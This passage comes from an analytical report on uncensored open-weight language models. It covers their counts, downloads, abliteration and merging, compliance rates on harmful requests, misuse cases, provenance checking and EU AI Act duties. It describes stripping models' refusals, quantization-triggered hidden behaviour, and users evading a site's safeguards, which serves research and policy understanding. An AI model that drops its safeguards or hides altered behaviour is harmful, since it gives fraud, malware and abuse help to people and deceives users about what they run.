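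10a Labs searched with 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and added everything published by 15 known producers. The language model GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 candidates and rejected 30.3% as false hits. No human checked GPT-5's labels, and 10a Labs didn't measure their error rate. If 30.3% of Sokhansanj's repositories were also false hits, about 6,000 would remain, but Sokhansanj used different keywords, so the share of false hits was probably different.

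| | Lin and colleagues | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | up to July 2025 | up to September 2025 | January 2024 to March 2026 |
| Method of sorting | neural network | keywords and filters | GPT-5 |
| Total | 11,598 | 8,608 | 12,182 |
| Compressed copies | 8,647 | at least 4,609 (GGUF only) | 8,164 |
| Merges | 744 | no separate count | 547 |

Most of the models in the totals of "over 11,000" and "over 12,000" are compressed copies of other models. Without these copies, Lin and colleagues' list shrinks to 2,951 models, and 10a Labs' to 4,018, of which 3,471 are originals and 547 are merges. The two counts are reasonably close, given that 10a Labs collected data for eight months longer but left out everything published before 2024. A realistic estimate for early 2026 is a few thousand distinct uncensored models.

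NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. The count probably includes quantized copies, because a search on the site returns every matching repository. NPR also cites research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that abliterated models now outnumber those uncensored by other methods. As recently as mid-2025, Lin and colleagues had found more models uncensored by training (1,620) than by abliteration (548).

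### How many downloads do they have?

The download figures differ even more than the counts. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies a total of

15,461 × 11,598 ≈ 179 million.

Sokhansanj, whose data is two months newer, found only 43.1 million downloads, close to the 38.4 million for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone. Download figures were missing for 837 of Sokhansanj's repositories, but these would have to be extraordinarily popular to close the gap with the older figure.

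Many of the 179 million downloads were of models that nobody had uncensored. Seven of the ten most downloaded models on Lin and colleagues' list are original releases by Mistral or by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and these account for 72.6 million downloads, about 40% of the total. Removing them leaves 107 million, still more than twice Sokhansanj's figure of 43.1 million. Some of the rest were downloads of other well-known models whose names contain none of Sokhansanj's keywords, such as Zephyr-7B-beta, with 6.9 million. Sokhansanj's figure is therefore the more useful estimate for models that someone altered on purpose, though still a rough one.

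Two of Sokhansanj's download figures also contradict each other. The study gives 2.76 million downloads for more than 4,500 GGUF repositories, but 9.2 million for the account mradermacher alone, which publishes mainly GGUF files. Sokhansanj excluded a third of the repositories from the format analysis because their labels were unclear, but kept nearly all the GGUF ones, so the exclusions probably don't explain the gap. The two numbers may cover different periods, since Hugging Face publishes downloads both for the past month and for all time.

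The contradiction undermines the study's conclusion that people mostly download uncensored models at full precision, with quantized copies accounting for 10.1% of downloads. Sokhansanj assigned any repository without a stated bit width to the "32-bit" group. Mradermacher's repositories typically hold many sizes and have names that end in "GGUF" without giving a bit width, so many of them may have ended up in that group. If all of the account's downloads were GGUF files, GGUF's share would be at least 21%. The journal published a two-page correction to *Uncensored AI in the Wild* in January 2026, so numbers from the October 2025 version are worth checking against it.

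A few accounts receive most of the downloads, and the typical uncensored variant has few. In Sokhansanj's data, the five most downloaded accounts had 60.6% of all downloads and the top 20 had 85.8%. On Lin and colleagues' list, only about 8% of models had more than 10,000 downloads.

Direct evidence of use is even scarcer. A scan of 175,108 Ollama servers found 201 with "uncensored" system prompts, but that figure is a minimum and is based on prompts rather than weights. Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a commercial service that gives programmers access to models from many companies. People who want such a model generally have to run it themselves, so their use goes uncounted.

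### From one original to many copies

10a Labs divides suppliers of uncensored variants into producers, who alter models, and redistributors, who repackage the altered models. It found at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors. Only 24% of producers also redistribute, and 61% of producers published a single model.

There were 2.4 repackaged copies for each original on average. Popular producers raise this average a lot. The account huihui-ai published 192 originals, which other people turned into about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. For everyone else, the average is

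(8,164 − 1,800) ÷ (3,471 − 192) ≈ 1.9 copies.

Even this may be slightly too high, because some copies were probably made from merges or from models older than 2024, which 10a Labs doesn't count as originals. But one repository often holds the same model in many sizes, so there are far more files than repositories.

Three accounts made 52% of the copies. Mradermacher made 2,905, and Triangle104, which has since disappeared from Hugging Face, made 936. A third account made 364, but it has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, so its uncensored models are plainly a by-product of converting nearly everything. 10a Labs lists uncensored models as 6% of this third account's output, but 364 out of 26,000 is 1.4%, so the percentages must use a smaller total. The 80% listed for mradermacher may have the same problem, so it may not show that the account specialises in uncensored models. Mradermacher's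 volunteers quantize whatever people request, and many of the requests are evidently for uncensored models.

These copies also spread beyond Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues searched five other hosting sites and found a third of their 11,598 models on at least one of them, mostly on the Chinese sites OpenCSG and ModelScope. Removing one account would therefore probably not make a model unavailable.

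Production rose sharply in late 2025. Until then, abliterating a model required a working knowledge of its internals. In November, a new free tool that automates the work came into use, and 10a Labs attributes 132 of that month's originals to it, just over half. Producers published about 89 originals a month before the tool and about 338 afterwards. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055.

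The tool doesn't account for the whole increase. It produced 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period, people were still making about 155 models a month in other ways, well above the earlier average of 89. Output may already have been growing during the 22 months that average covers. Sokhansanj's data show a similar pattern in earlier years, with bursts of new uncensored variants after major open-weight releases and a slowdown in mid-2025, when fewer notable models came out.

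Producers mostly start from popular models that run on home computers. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of repositories are for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Chinese models, mainly Qwen, made up 1% of new repositories in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and have since stayed between 43% and 51%. Huihui-ai prefers Chinese models, but some other leading producers still work mainly with Western ones. 10a Labs concludes that producers choose Qwen because so many people use it, not because it comes from China.

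### How often do they comply?

Sokhansanj's averages, 80.0% compliance for 20 uncensored variants and 19.2% for unmodified models, come from a test with 50 unsafe requests and only 5 unmodified models. GPT-5 judged the answers, and partial help counted as compliance. (10a Labs quotes 74.1% for the variants, from an earlier version of the study.)

The automatic judge, GPT-5, seems to have been accurate. Sokhansanj labelled 300 answers by hand for whether the model had complied, and GPT-5's labels matched in 99.7% of them. Labels from Llama 3.3 70B, which was also considered as the judge, matched in only 68.3%.

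The requests are a bigger problem because they mix serious harm with political speech, and the average combines the two. DeepSeek's R1 model drafted the requests and Sokhansanj edited them, to avoid standard collections that makers of uncensored models might have trained on. Some are for obviously dangerous help, such as a script for defrauding elderly people, but more than half test rules specific to the European Union or China. One is for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, and another is for a post questioning the Communist Party's role in the Cultural Revolution. Many readers would see nothing unsafe in an answer to either. The clearer result is for the harmful instructions alone, where compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%.

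A proper comparison would also test each variant against the model it was made from, but Sokhansanj's unmodified group includes the originals of only a few of the 20 variants. Part of the 61-point gap could therefore come from differences between model families. One unmodified model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Qwen, complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%.

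Sokhansanj found no systematic effect of size or bit width. The second most compliant variant was a 5-bit GGUF file, and a model with 14 billion parameters came sixth. However, the sample favoured the largest model in each family. None of the variants with a stated size has fewer than 14 billion parameters, while the most common uncensored models have about 8 billion, so the test can't show how the variants that fit on an ordinary laptop behave. Small differences in rank also mean little, because each model received only 50 requests. A model that complied with 80% of them could have a true rate anywhere from about 67% to 89%.

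A merge was the most compliant model tested, answering nearly every request. One of its parents, also tested, refused more often, but a single case can't establish that merging generally makes models more compliant.

Lin and colleagues compared 12 variants for each of four methods with their parent models, putting 55 harmful requests to every model. The table gives the share of answers that contained no known refusal phrase.

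| How the variant was made | Parent models | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Abliteration | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Merging | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Compression | 71.9% | 68.1% |

Matching phrases is a crude way to detect refusals, as the tests of quantized models showed. But two language models also rated how harmful the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5, and their ratings were broadly consistent with the phrase-matching results. Both sets of ratings averaged 1.5 for the parent models and more than 4 for the abliterated variants. Kharinaev and colleagues found a difference in the same direction between an original Llama model and its abliterated version.

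Most of the parents in the last two rows were already uncensored, and compressed copies stayed about as uncensored as their parents, which is why the redistributors matter. Merges also answered requests at rates close to their parents' average. In one example, parents that answered 85% and 47% of the requests produced a merge that answered 58%. Sokhansanj's unusually compliant merge may therefore not be typical.

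Uncensored models still refuse some requests, contrary to NPR's headline that they will never say no. Across all the uncensored models in Lin and colleagues' test, 69% of answers contained no refusal phrase. The share was 89% for requests about malware but only 40% for adult content. An "uncensored" label is good evidence that a model refuses less than its original, but finding out how much less requires testing it.

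### Who builds applications on them?

10a Labs searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found 1,643 applications that include, recommend or default to an uncensored model. Of these, 37% are general chatbots, 16% are cybersecurity tools and 16% process documents. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to 140 to 188 a month in late 2025. This growth began before the automated tool came out, so a larger supply of models can't have started it. 10a Labs thinks easier installation did. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of the applications, and 30% use models from the Dolphin family, which a user can install from Ollama's library with one command.

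10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. It defines this as software designed for hacking, fraud or making malware, or for content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. The last part of the definition is broad enough to include erotic fiction. It labelled the other 75% "ambiguous", so even a document reader that happens to use an uncensored model could not be classed as harmless.

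Lin and colleagues reached a very different result in an earlier and smaller search. Two security specialists read the code and descriptions of candidate projects and identified 229 applications that used uncensored models. They considered most of these benign and 14, or 6%, malicious. They classified those 14 as "not safe for work" role-play or storytelling, such as a chatbot that imitates Hitler and produces hateful text. The share of malicious applications may have risen since then, but the two studies also used different criteria for what counts as malicious, which alone could explain much of the gap.

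These counts also don't measure use. GitHub users had starred the 1,643 applications about 11,600 times in total, an average of 7 stars each. Many are probably personal projects that only their authors have ever run.

Companies also commission uncensored variants, as Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, did when it had the creator of the Dolphin family make one from a Mistral model. Volunteers then published 73 repackaged copies of it on Hugging Face, as they do with hobbyists' models.

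### Legitimate uses and documented misuse

Many people want uncensored models for lawful purposes. The chief executive of the security company Alice told NPR that such models help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals, and a researcher at NCITE added that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Ordinary models also refuse harmless requests, which is a nuisance for anyone who works with sensitive subjects. The programmer behind the automated tool objects to restrictions on political grounds, telling NPR that a few companies decide what AI may say and that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power.

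Makers' descriptions suggest that their models are meant for sex and fiction much more often than for hacking. In Lin and colleagues' data, 3,446 models (30%) mention sexual or other adult role-play and 2,369 mention adult storytelling, while 413 (4%) mention offensive cybersecurity and 390 mention medical advice or anatomy. The researchers class all of these as "malicious functionalities", a label that is hard to defend for models that answer questions about anatomy or write erotica for adults.

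Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that ran on uncensored open-weight models, including 37 that offered sexual role-play and 10 that offered help with hacking or malicious code. More than three quarters of the role-play sites had characters that users could use for sexual scenarios involving children. One of the sites, Muah.AI, had over 14,000 active users, and journalists had reported that its prompts described child sexual abuse. The site later adopted rules against such prompts, but some users found ways around them. Two of the models behind this commercial service were GGUF copies of uncensored Dolphin models. A third party had quantized them and the site had renamed them, so customers couldn't tell from the names what they were using.

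Lin and colleagues also searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that involved uncensored models. Most advertised services. In the others, experienced users explained how to build a free substitute for the criminal chatbots on sale. This confirms that criminals are interested in these models, though 32 listings is few for three large forums.

The other reports are anecdotes. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building, according to a monitoring group that NPR cites. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted to make scam calls with AI was advised to try the automated tool. It isn't clear in either case that the model gave useful help or that anyone committed the crime.

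### From compliance to harm

A compliance rate measures how often a model answers. The instructions in an answer can cause harm only if they are also correct, add something the person couldn't easily have found elsewhere, and reach someone willing to act on them. Neither Sokhansanj nor Lin and colleagues had experts check whether the instructions would work. When a language model rates an answer 5 out of 5 for harmfulness, the score reflects what the text appears to offer, so a confident but useless recipe could score as high as a working one.

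NPR notes that people have also used popular chatbots with their safeguards intact to plan mass violence. The most capable models are closed, and open-weight models are less than a year behind them, according to the International AI Safety Report. That gap may matter for demanding work such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, but a criminal can combine an uncensored model with a more capable one. Sokhansanj describes an experiment in which researchers drafted simple ransomware with an uncensored model and had a more capable, safety-trained model improve it.

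Compliance rates can also understate the danger. The NCITE researcher who spoke to NPR was less worried about the information than about the tone of some abliterated models, which cheerfully praised a user's plan to build a bomb. That encouragement could harm an isolated person even if every technical detail were wrong. The tests described above used single requests, so they don't measure the effects of talking to such a model every day.

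## Can a downloader tell what a file is?

A downloader can only partly tell what a file is. A model's page on Hugging Face usually lists who published the file and which model it supposedly came from, but the uploader supplies nearly all of this information, and Hugging Face's documentation doesn't describe any check of the named model. With some effort, an outsider can often confirm which family of models a file belongs to. It is much harder to confirm that nobody altered the model's behaviour before quantizing it.

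### What the page declares

A model card is a repository's description page, and it starts with labels for details such as the licence, languages and training data. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes a base-model field, where the uploader names the model the file was made from, or several models for a merge. The site then infers how they are related and shows one of four types: quantized, merge, finetune or adapter (a small set of extra weights that people load together with a base model). Uploaders can also set the type themselves. The site does not check whether they named the right base model.

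Many programs fill in labels automatically during an upload, and people can edit them afterwards, but the labels are optional. *Building a model card*, from Hugging Face's beginner course, recommends a card but doesn't require one. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* suggests putting quantized versions in a separate repository that links to the original through the base-model field.

The base_model field records only one generation of a model's ancestry. In *Add base_model*, a Hugging Face employee, julien-c, asked the account bartowski to fill it in for a copy of Codestral, a Mistral model for programming. The discussion turned to merges, because a quantized copy of a merge can't list both the merge and the merge's parents. The answer was that the field means the most immediate parent, and that users can follow the chain back from there. This works only if every model in the chain still exists.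 Horwitz and colleagues found that 1,612 of 33,870 source models, nearly 5%, had been deleted. The deletion of one, a version of the image model Stable Diffusion, left 3,038 broken references.

Uploaders can also add a "not-for-all-audiences" label, which makes visitors click through a message before they can read the card. The label is about adult content and isn't a reliable sign that a model won't refuse requests. An abliterated model for programmers may not have it. A model that writes erotica may have the label and still refuse to help with fraud.

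### Reading a repository name

The full name of the Codestral copy is bartowski/Codestral-22B-v0.1-GGUF.

| Part of the name | Meaning |
|---|---|
| bartowski | the account that published the copy |
| Codestral | the base model |
| 22B | about 22 billion parameters |
| v0.1 | the version of the base model, not of the copy |
| GGUF | the file format |

The repository name doesn't indicate any alteration, as expected for a plain quantization. An uncensored variant usually has a word such as "abliterated" after the base model's name. The repository name also omits the bit width, because one repository normally holds several sizes, and labels such as Q4_K_M are in the individual file names. It doesn't include the developer, Mistral, either.

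Uploaders don't always follow these customs. In l3utterfly/mistral-7b-v0.1-layla-v4, the base model comes first, then the name and version of a fine-tune. Endevor/InfinityRP-v1-7B has its own name and a size, but nothing that indicates the base model.

A more confusing example from the discussion with bartowski is mlabonne/Meta-Llama-3-120B-Instruct, which sounds like a release by Meta, though Meta never published a Llama 3 model of that size. Its base-model field lists Meta's 70-billion-parameter model seven times, so it is evidently a frankenmerge built from repeated layers of a single model. The only clue in the name that Meta didn't make it is the account before the slash, and when someone else quantizes the model, their account replaces that one. An Ollama short name like "qwen3:8b" contains even less information, with no account, format or bit width.

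### How reliable are the declarations?

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes the base-model field as "optional and unverified". Horwitz and colleagues report that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name a parent. Many of the rest have no parent because they were trained from scratch, but missing entries were common enough that the researchers inspected the 800 largest groups of related models by hand to fill them in.

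In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied the labels on a much larger scale, collecting them for 1.86 million Hugging Face models along with the text of every available card. They found a card for 67% of models. Horwitz and colleagues reported that over 60% had none, but the 67% figure is probably more reliable because Laufer and colleagues requested each card individually. Cards are missing mostly from models with no declared parent or child. Nearly all other models have one, though some cards are only a few characters long.

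Laufer and colleagues used the declared links to compare each model's licence label with its parent's. The labels differed in 14.98% of 320,065 links, or about 48,000 cases. To check whether these changes had a direction, they ranked 20 common licences so that as many changes as possible went from a higher licence to a lower one. The best ranking fits 84% of the changes, whereas random changes would fit only about half. Near the top are mostly the licences of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, along with others that restrict use. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 are mostly lower down, as are those that require derived works to stay open.

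The Gemma licence, for example, most often changed to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which includes Gemma's ban on sexually explicit uses or its requirement to give every recipient a copy of the terms. People who rely on the label of such a copy would not know that Google had set any conditions. Some licence changes are legitimate, so 14.98% isn't an error rate. The study also covers only declared links to parent models, and uploaders who leave out the parent may also be careless about the licence.

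On average, a parent's model card is also about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivative models have a card with a phrase such as "automatically generated". Laufer and colleagues saw this phrase only in fine-tunes and adapters, possibly because the scripts that quantizers use to write their cards word it differently. A short card matters little if it links to a detailed one for the original, but it matters more when the parent is missing or is itself a poorly described merge.

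Licence labels also change when programmers build models into software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced popular models into GitHub projects and found licence conflicts in 128,568 of 362,424 links, or 35.5%. In 85% of the conflicts, the model had a special machine-learning licence and the software had a permissive one.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the rules used. The rate was 3.2% with a compatibility table based on the European Commission's, and 1.1% with an earlier research team's table. The higher figure comes from an added rule that software must include the terms of a machine-learning licence. The researchers linked software to models by finding code that loads a model. Such a program may download the model from Hugging Face when it runs, and then the program's licence covers only the program. The study is therefore better evidence that a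 model's terms are rarely visible to users of the software than that a third of these projects break the rules.

A model's licence label, even when accurate, may be the only licensing information provided. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,077 models labelled with one of three permissive licences. Of these, 95.8% didn't include the text of the licence, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among the GitHub applications in the same study, 74.2% had both.

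### Checksums, signatures and repeated conversions

A checksum is a number calculated from all the bytes in a file, and changing even one byte produces a different number. If the checksum of a downloaded file matches the one recorded at upload, the file wasn't damaged during the download. A match also rules out a swap after upload, unless whoever swapped the file could replace the recorded checksum too.

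A matching checksum doesn't show that the file came from the model named on the page. An uploader who quantizes the wrong model still gets a valid checksum for it. Comparing a modified copy's checksum with the original's doesn't help either, because, as *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) points out, any change to the weights breaks the match. Checksums are more useful for exact copies. A claimed re-upload of Qwen's own Q4_K_M file, for instance, should have the same checksum as Qwen's file.

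A digital signature adds the publisher's identity. The publisher creates it from the file with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed exactly this file. The publisher could also sign a statement that gives the original's checksum, the version of llama.cpp and the settings. This would record who claimed what, but people would still have to trust the claim.

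A tester can check the uploader's claim directly by repeating the conversion. The tester quantizes the original with the same version of llama.cpp, settings and importance matrix, then compares the weights in the two files, because checksums of the whole files might differ only in reflecting different metadata. If all the weights match, the uploader's file contains what the uploader said it does. The tester then has their own copy and no longer needs the uploader's, so this check makes most sense when one person does it for many others.

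The tester needs the uploader's recipe, which isn't always available (mradermacher's calibration text is unpublished, for example). Without it, a tester can still restore the quantized weights and compare them with the original weights, which rounding should have changed only slightly. With the step of 0.05 in the earlier example, a weight of 0.21 might come back as 0.19 or 0.23 but is unlikely to come back as 0.34. Many errors of that size would mean the copy was made from other weights or the conversion went wrong.

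### Inferring the parent from the weights

Several research teams have built tools that identify a model's relatives without any information from the uploader. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples the weights of two models at the same positions and measures how similar they are. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it reads 100 to 300 MB instead of about 15 GB. It can also read GGUF files, after restoring the weights and undoing a reordering that the conversion script applies to Llama-type models.

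In one reported test, a tool compared a Q4_K_M file of Mistral 7B with the original model and found a similarity of 0.998, where 1 is the maximum. The file's similarity to an unrelated model of the same shape was 0.003. In a wider test of 15 models, the tool found the right parent for all 13 that had one among the candidates and made no false match in 107 other comparisons. This is a good result, but the test was so small that the tool could still be missing up to about a fifth of related models.

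Thakur and Khoury's method also distinguished related from unrelated models without error, including 8-bit and 6-bit copies. The language models in that test had about 30 million parameters, less than 1% of the size of Llama 3.1 8B, and none of the copies was 4-bit. The method can show that two models share an ancestor, but not which came first. Upload dates usually show the order. Horwitz and colleagues found that the parent was uploaded first in 99.73% of declared parent-child pairs.

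Results for other formats are more mixed. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares several such methods on models quantized with GPTQ. One remained stable on most models but not on OLMo 2 7B, while two others still measured fairly high similarity.

Identifying a model's family is easier than finding its exact parent. Horwitz and colleagues tried to reconstruct three families from weights, upload dates and the known parents of merges, and got 79% to 85% of the links right. Quantized copies caused much of the difficulty, because a copy is almost as close to the original's other relatives as the original is. The researchers dealt with this by assuming that nobody builds models on a quantized copy, which is true of 99.41% of declared quantized copies. Without this assumption, accuracy for the Llama family fell from 80% to 37%.

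The same problem makes it hard to recognise an uncensored model after quantization. A similarity of 0.998 corresponds to an angle of about

arccos(0.998) ≈ 3.6 degrees

between the two sets of weights. When Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model, the angle was less than 1 degree in every layer. So 4-bit rounding can move the weights further than fine-tuning does, although these two figures come from different models. If someone quantized an uncensored fine-tune of Mistral 7B to Q4_K_M, the copy could also score about 0.998 against Mistral's original. A tester would have to compare it with the uncensored model as well and see which was closer. The reference database of Bin Adil and Aamir's tool contains 37 foundation models, so by itself it would mostly identify the family.

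It is sometimes possible to work out the recipe of a merge. In the earlier example of a linear average, the parents' first weights were 0.58 and 0.52 and the merged weight was 0.55. If w is the first parent's share, then

w × 0.58 + (1 − w) × 0.52 = 0.55,

so w is 0.5. The second weight gives the same answer. Bin Adil and Aamir do this with hundreds of thousands of sampled weights and look for the shares that fit best. For one DARE-TIES merge with a published recipe, their estimates were within 0.011 of the true shares. The tester has to include the right parents among the candidates, however, and the tool doesn't attempt frankenmerges.

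### Inferring the parent from the answers

People who use a model through a website can't inspect its weights, but they can compare its answers with those of a known model. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) does this with multiple-choice questions that the known model consistently gets wrong in a way that few unrelated models do. It uses wrong answers because many models share the right ones. In one example with 40 questions, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as its base model on 39, while the separately trained Qwen3-1.7B did so on 10.

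Across 770 pairs of models, the method detected 87.8% of related pairs while wrongly matching 1% of unrelated ones. The related pairs include quantized copies along with other kinds of variant, so this isn't a detection rate for quantized files alone. Even 1% adds up if a tester compares a file with many candidates. With 37 unrelated models, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − 0.99³⁷ ≈ 31%,

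assuming that the errors are independent. Zhang and colleagues also assume that nobody has adapted the model to evade the test. An earlier study, *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), used more than 600 models from Hugging Face, but none had more than 4 billion parameters, and the most common models on exposed Ollama servers are larger than that.

Matching answers also don't show whether someone has removed a model's refusals. An abliterated Llama scored the same as the original on Kharinaev and colleagues' multiple-choice test, so a method like this would probably identify it, correctly, as a relative of Llama, but the downloader still wouldn't know how it handles harmful requests.

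### Tampering and real disputes

Repeating the conversion doesn't rule out tampering. Research has shown that a model can behave well at full precision but differently once quantized. A second conversion would reproduce that behaviour, so only testing the quantized file could reveal it.

People can also alter the chat template embedded in a file. The template is readable text, so a tester can compare it with the developer's current version. A difference is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove bad intent, since templates also go wrong by accident and uploaders sometimes correct them. Testing can also only show how the model responds to the prompts someone thought to try.

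Bin Adil and Aamir describe three real disputes over models, all about developers' claims:

- In June 2024, the Llama3-V project turned out to be largely copied from another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.
- In September 2024, people compared the weights of Reflection-70B, which had been promoted as a breakthrough fine-tune, and found that the claims about it didn't hold up.
- In July 2025, an anonymous group reported that a statistical pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE had a correlation of 0.927 with the pattern in Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically reach 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Qwen's.

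In each case, outsiders with the right skills happened to take an interest in a prominent model. An obscure volunteer's 4-bit copy is unlikely to get the same attention. None of the three disputes was about a tampered community quantization, but this is weak evidence that tampering is rare, because a tampered file that nobody examines would never lead to a dispute.

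## Who is responsible in law and under the licences?

Most people who publish a quantization, merge or uncensored variant take on none of the developer's duties under the EU's AI Act, and the new AI safety laws of California and New York don't apply to them either. Companies that build products on these files have more legal responsibility. A licence binds nearly everyone involved, but developers seem to very rarely enforce their licences against variants.

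The AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system professionally. The European Commission explains in its answers to companies' questions that a model alone isn't a system. It becomes part of one when somebody adds components such as a user interface. Meta is therefore the provider of the model Llama 3.1 8B. A company that builds a chat app around it is the provider of a system, and a firm whose staff use the app is a deployer. Someone who chats with the model for private purposes has none of these roles.

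### When does a modifier become the provider?

The Act doesn't specify when someone who changes another company's model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when this happens. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

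The guidelines apply to general-purpose models. As a rule of thumb, these can generate language and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, an amount typical of a model with about a billion parameters. Nearly all the chat models that people run at home qualify. When a developer quantizes or merges its own model, the Commission regards the result as the same model, so Qwen's official GGUF files don't make Qwen the provider of a new model.

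Someone who modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is that the modification takes more than a third of the computing operations used to train the original.

For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token:

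6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Running a text through the model without training takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so calibrating a quantization on a million tokens takes

2 × 8 billion × 1 million = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations.

| Change to the 8-billion-parameter model | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrating a quantization on 1 million tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1/15,000,000 |
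| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1/50,000 |
| Running 1 billion tokens through the model without training | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1/15,000 |
| Further training on 5 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10²³ | the whole threshold |

A volunteer would have to calibrate 15 million quantizations to use that much computing power. The figure for calibration may be too high for this purpose, because calibration collects statistics, and for ordinary models the Commission counts only operations that contribute directly to updating the parameters.

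Some developers don't publish how much text they trained on. If a modifier can't find or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold for an ordinary model falls to a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². That is a seventh of the threshold in the example, but about two million times the compute used for calibration.

The consultation draft proposed a stricter, fixed threshold of 3 × 10²¹ operations for ordinary models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model would have reached it at about 62 billion tokens, which a well-funded company could manage. Under the final rule, the same model would need 5 trillion tokens. The Commission acknowledges that few current modifications may meet the criterion and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

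*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Orrick, notes that the guidelines don't specify whether several modifications by the same company count together. The same uncertainty applies when ten people each fine-tune the previous person's model. Each person could stay well below the one-third threshold while the last model differs greatly from the first.

Many volunteers may be outside these rules because the Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A company that uploads free files to promote its product probably meets this definition. A hobbyist who shares a quantization with strangers probably doesn't, though the Commission gives no example of this kind. Some accounts can be hard to classify, such as bartowski, which publishes its own files and also curates models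 for LM Studio.

### Do merges and removed refusals count?

When someone combines the weights of several models, the operations used to train those weights count towards the merged model's cumulative total, according to an annex from the European Commission. Averaging two 8-billion-parameter models takes perhaps 10¹¹ operations, which on its own would be even further from the threshold than a calibration.

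That total matters mainly for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations. A merge of two fine-tunes of the 8-billion-parameter model would total at most about 1.4 × 10²⁴, a seventh of that threshold, even counting their shared original training twice.

The Commission is very unlikely to have intended this way of counting to apply to the one-third rule, though it doesn't explicitly rule it out. If merging model B into model A counted as using all of B's training, nearly every merge would make its maker a provider. Hobbyists had already published thousands of merges when the Commission wrote that few modifications may meet the criterion.

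Abliteration can remove most of a model's refusals, yet it also falls far below the compute threshold because it needs no ordinary retraining. Even if a tool ran a billion tokens through the model while searching for the best edit, it would use 1/15,000 of the operations needed to reach the threshold.

The compute criterion is only indicative, however. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* says the underlying test is a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and Orrick likewise notes that compute isn't the only possible trigger. The European Commission's *General FAQ* takes a narrower line, telling modifiers that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically" when they exceed the one-third compute threshold.

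The broader test probably makes no difference for a small model. Removing refusals hardly changes what the model can do, and systemic risk in the Act means risk from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. An abliterated 8-billion-parameter model may help with fraud, but it doesn't have capabilities at that level.

The largest open-weight models are a harder case. By the same estimate, training a 405-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for the Act to presume systemic risk. Removing the model's refusals takes very little compute but might increase that risk considerably. Under the broader test, whoever removed them could become the provider of a systemic-risk model and have to evaluate its safety, mitigate risks and report incidents, which few volunteers could do. Under the narrower reading in the FAQ, that person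 would have no obligations.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, criticise the reliance on compute. They cite research in which a small amount of fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour broadly and unexpectedly, so neither the size of the dataset nor the number of operations is a reliable guide to risk. They propose keeping the one-third threshold but adding a "consequence scan", a short structured check for major new risks. A modifier would become a provider if they exceeded the threshold or the scan found such a risk. In one example, someone fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech. If only original developers had duties, nobody would have to assess the resulting chatbot, because the developer didn't make the change and a chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system.

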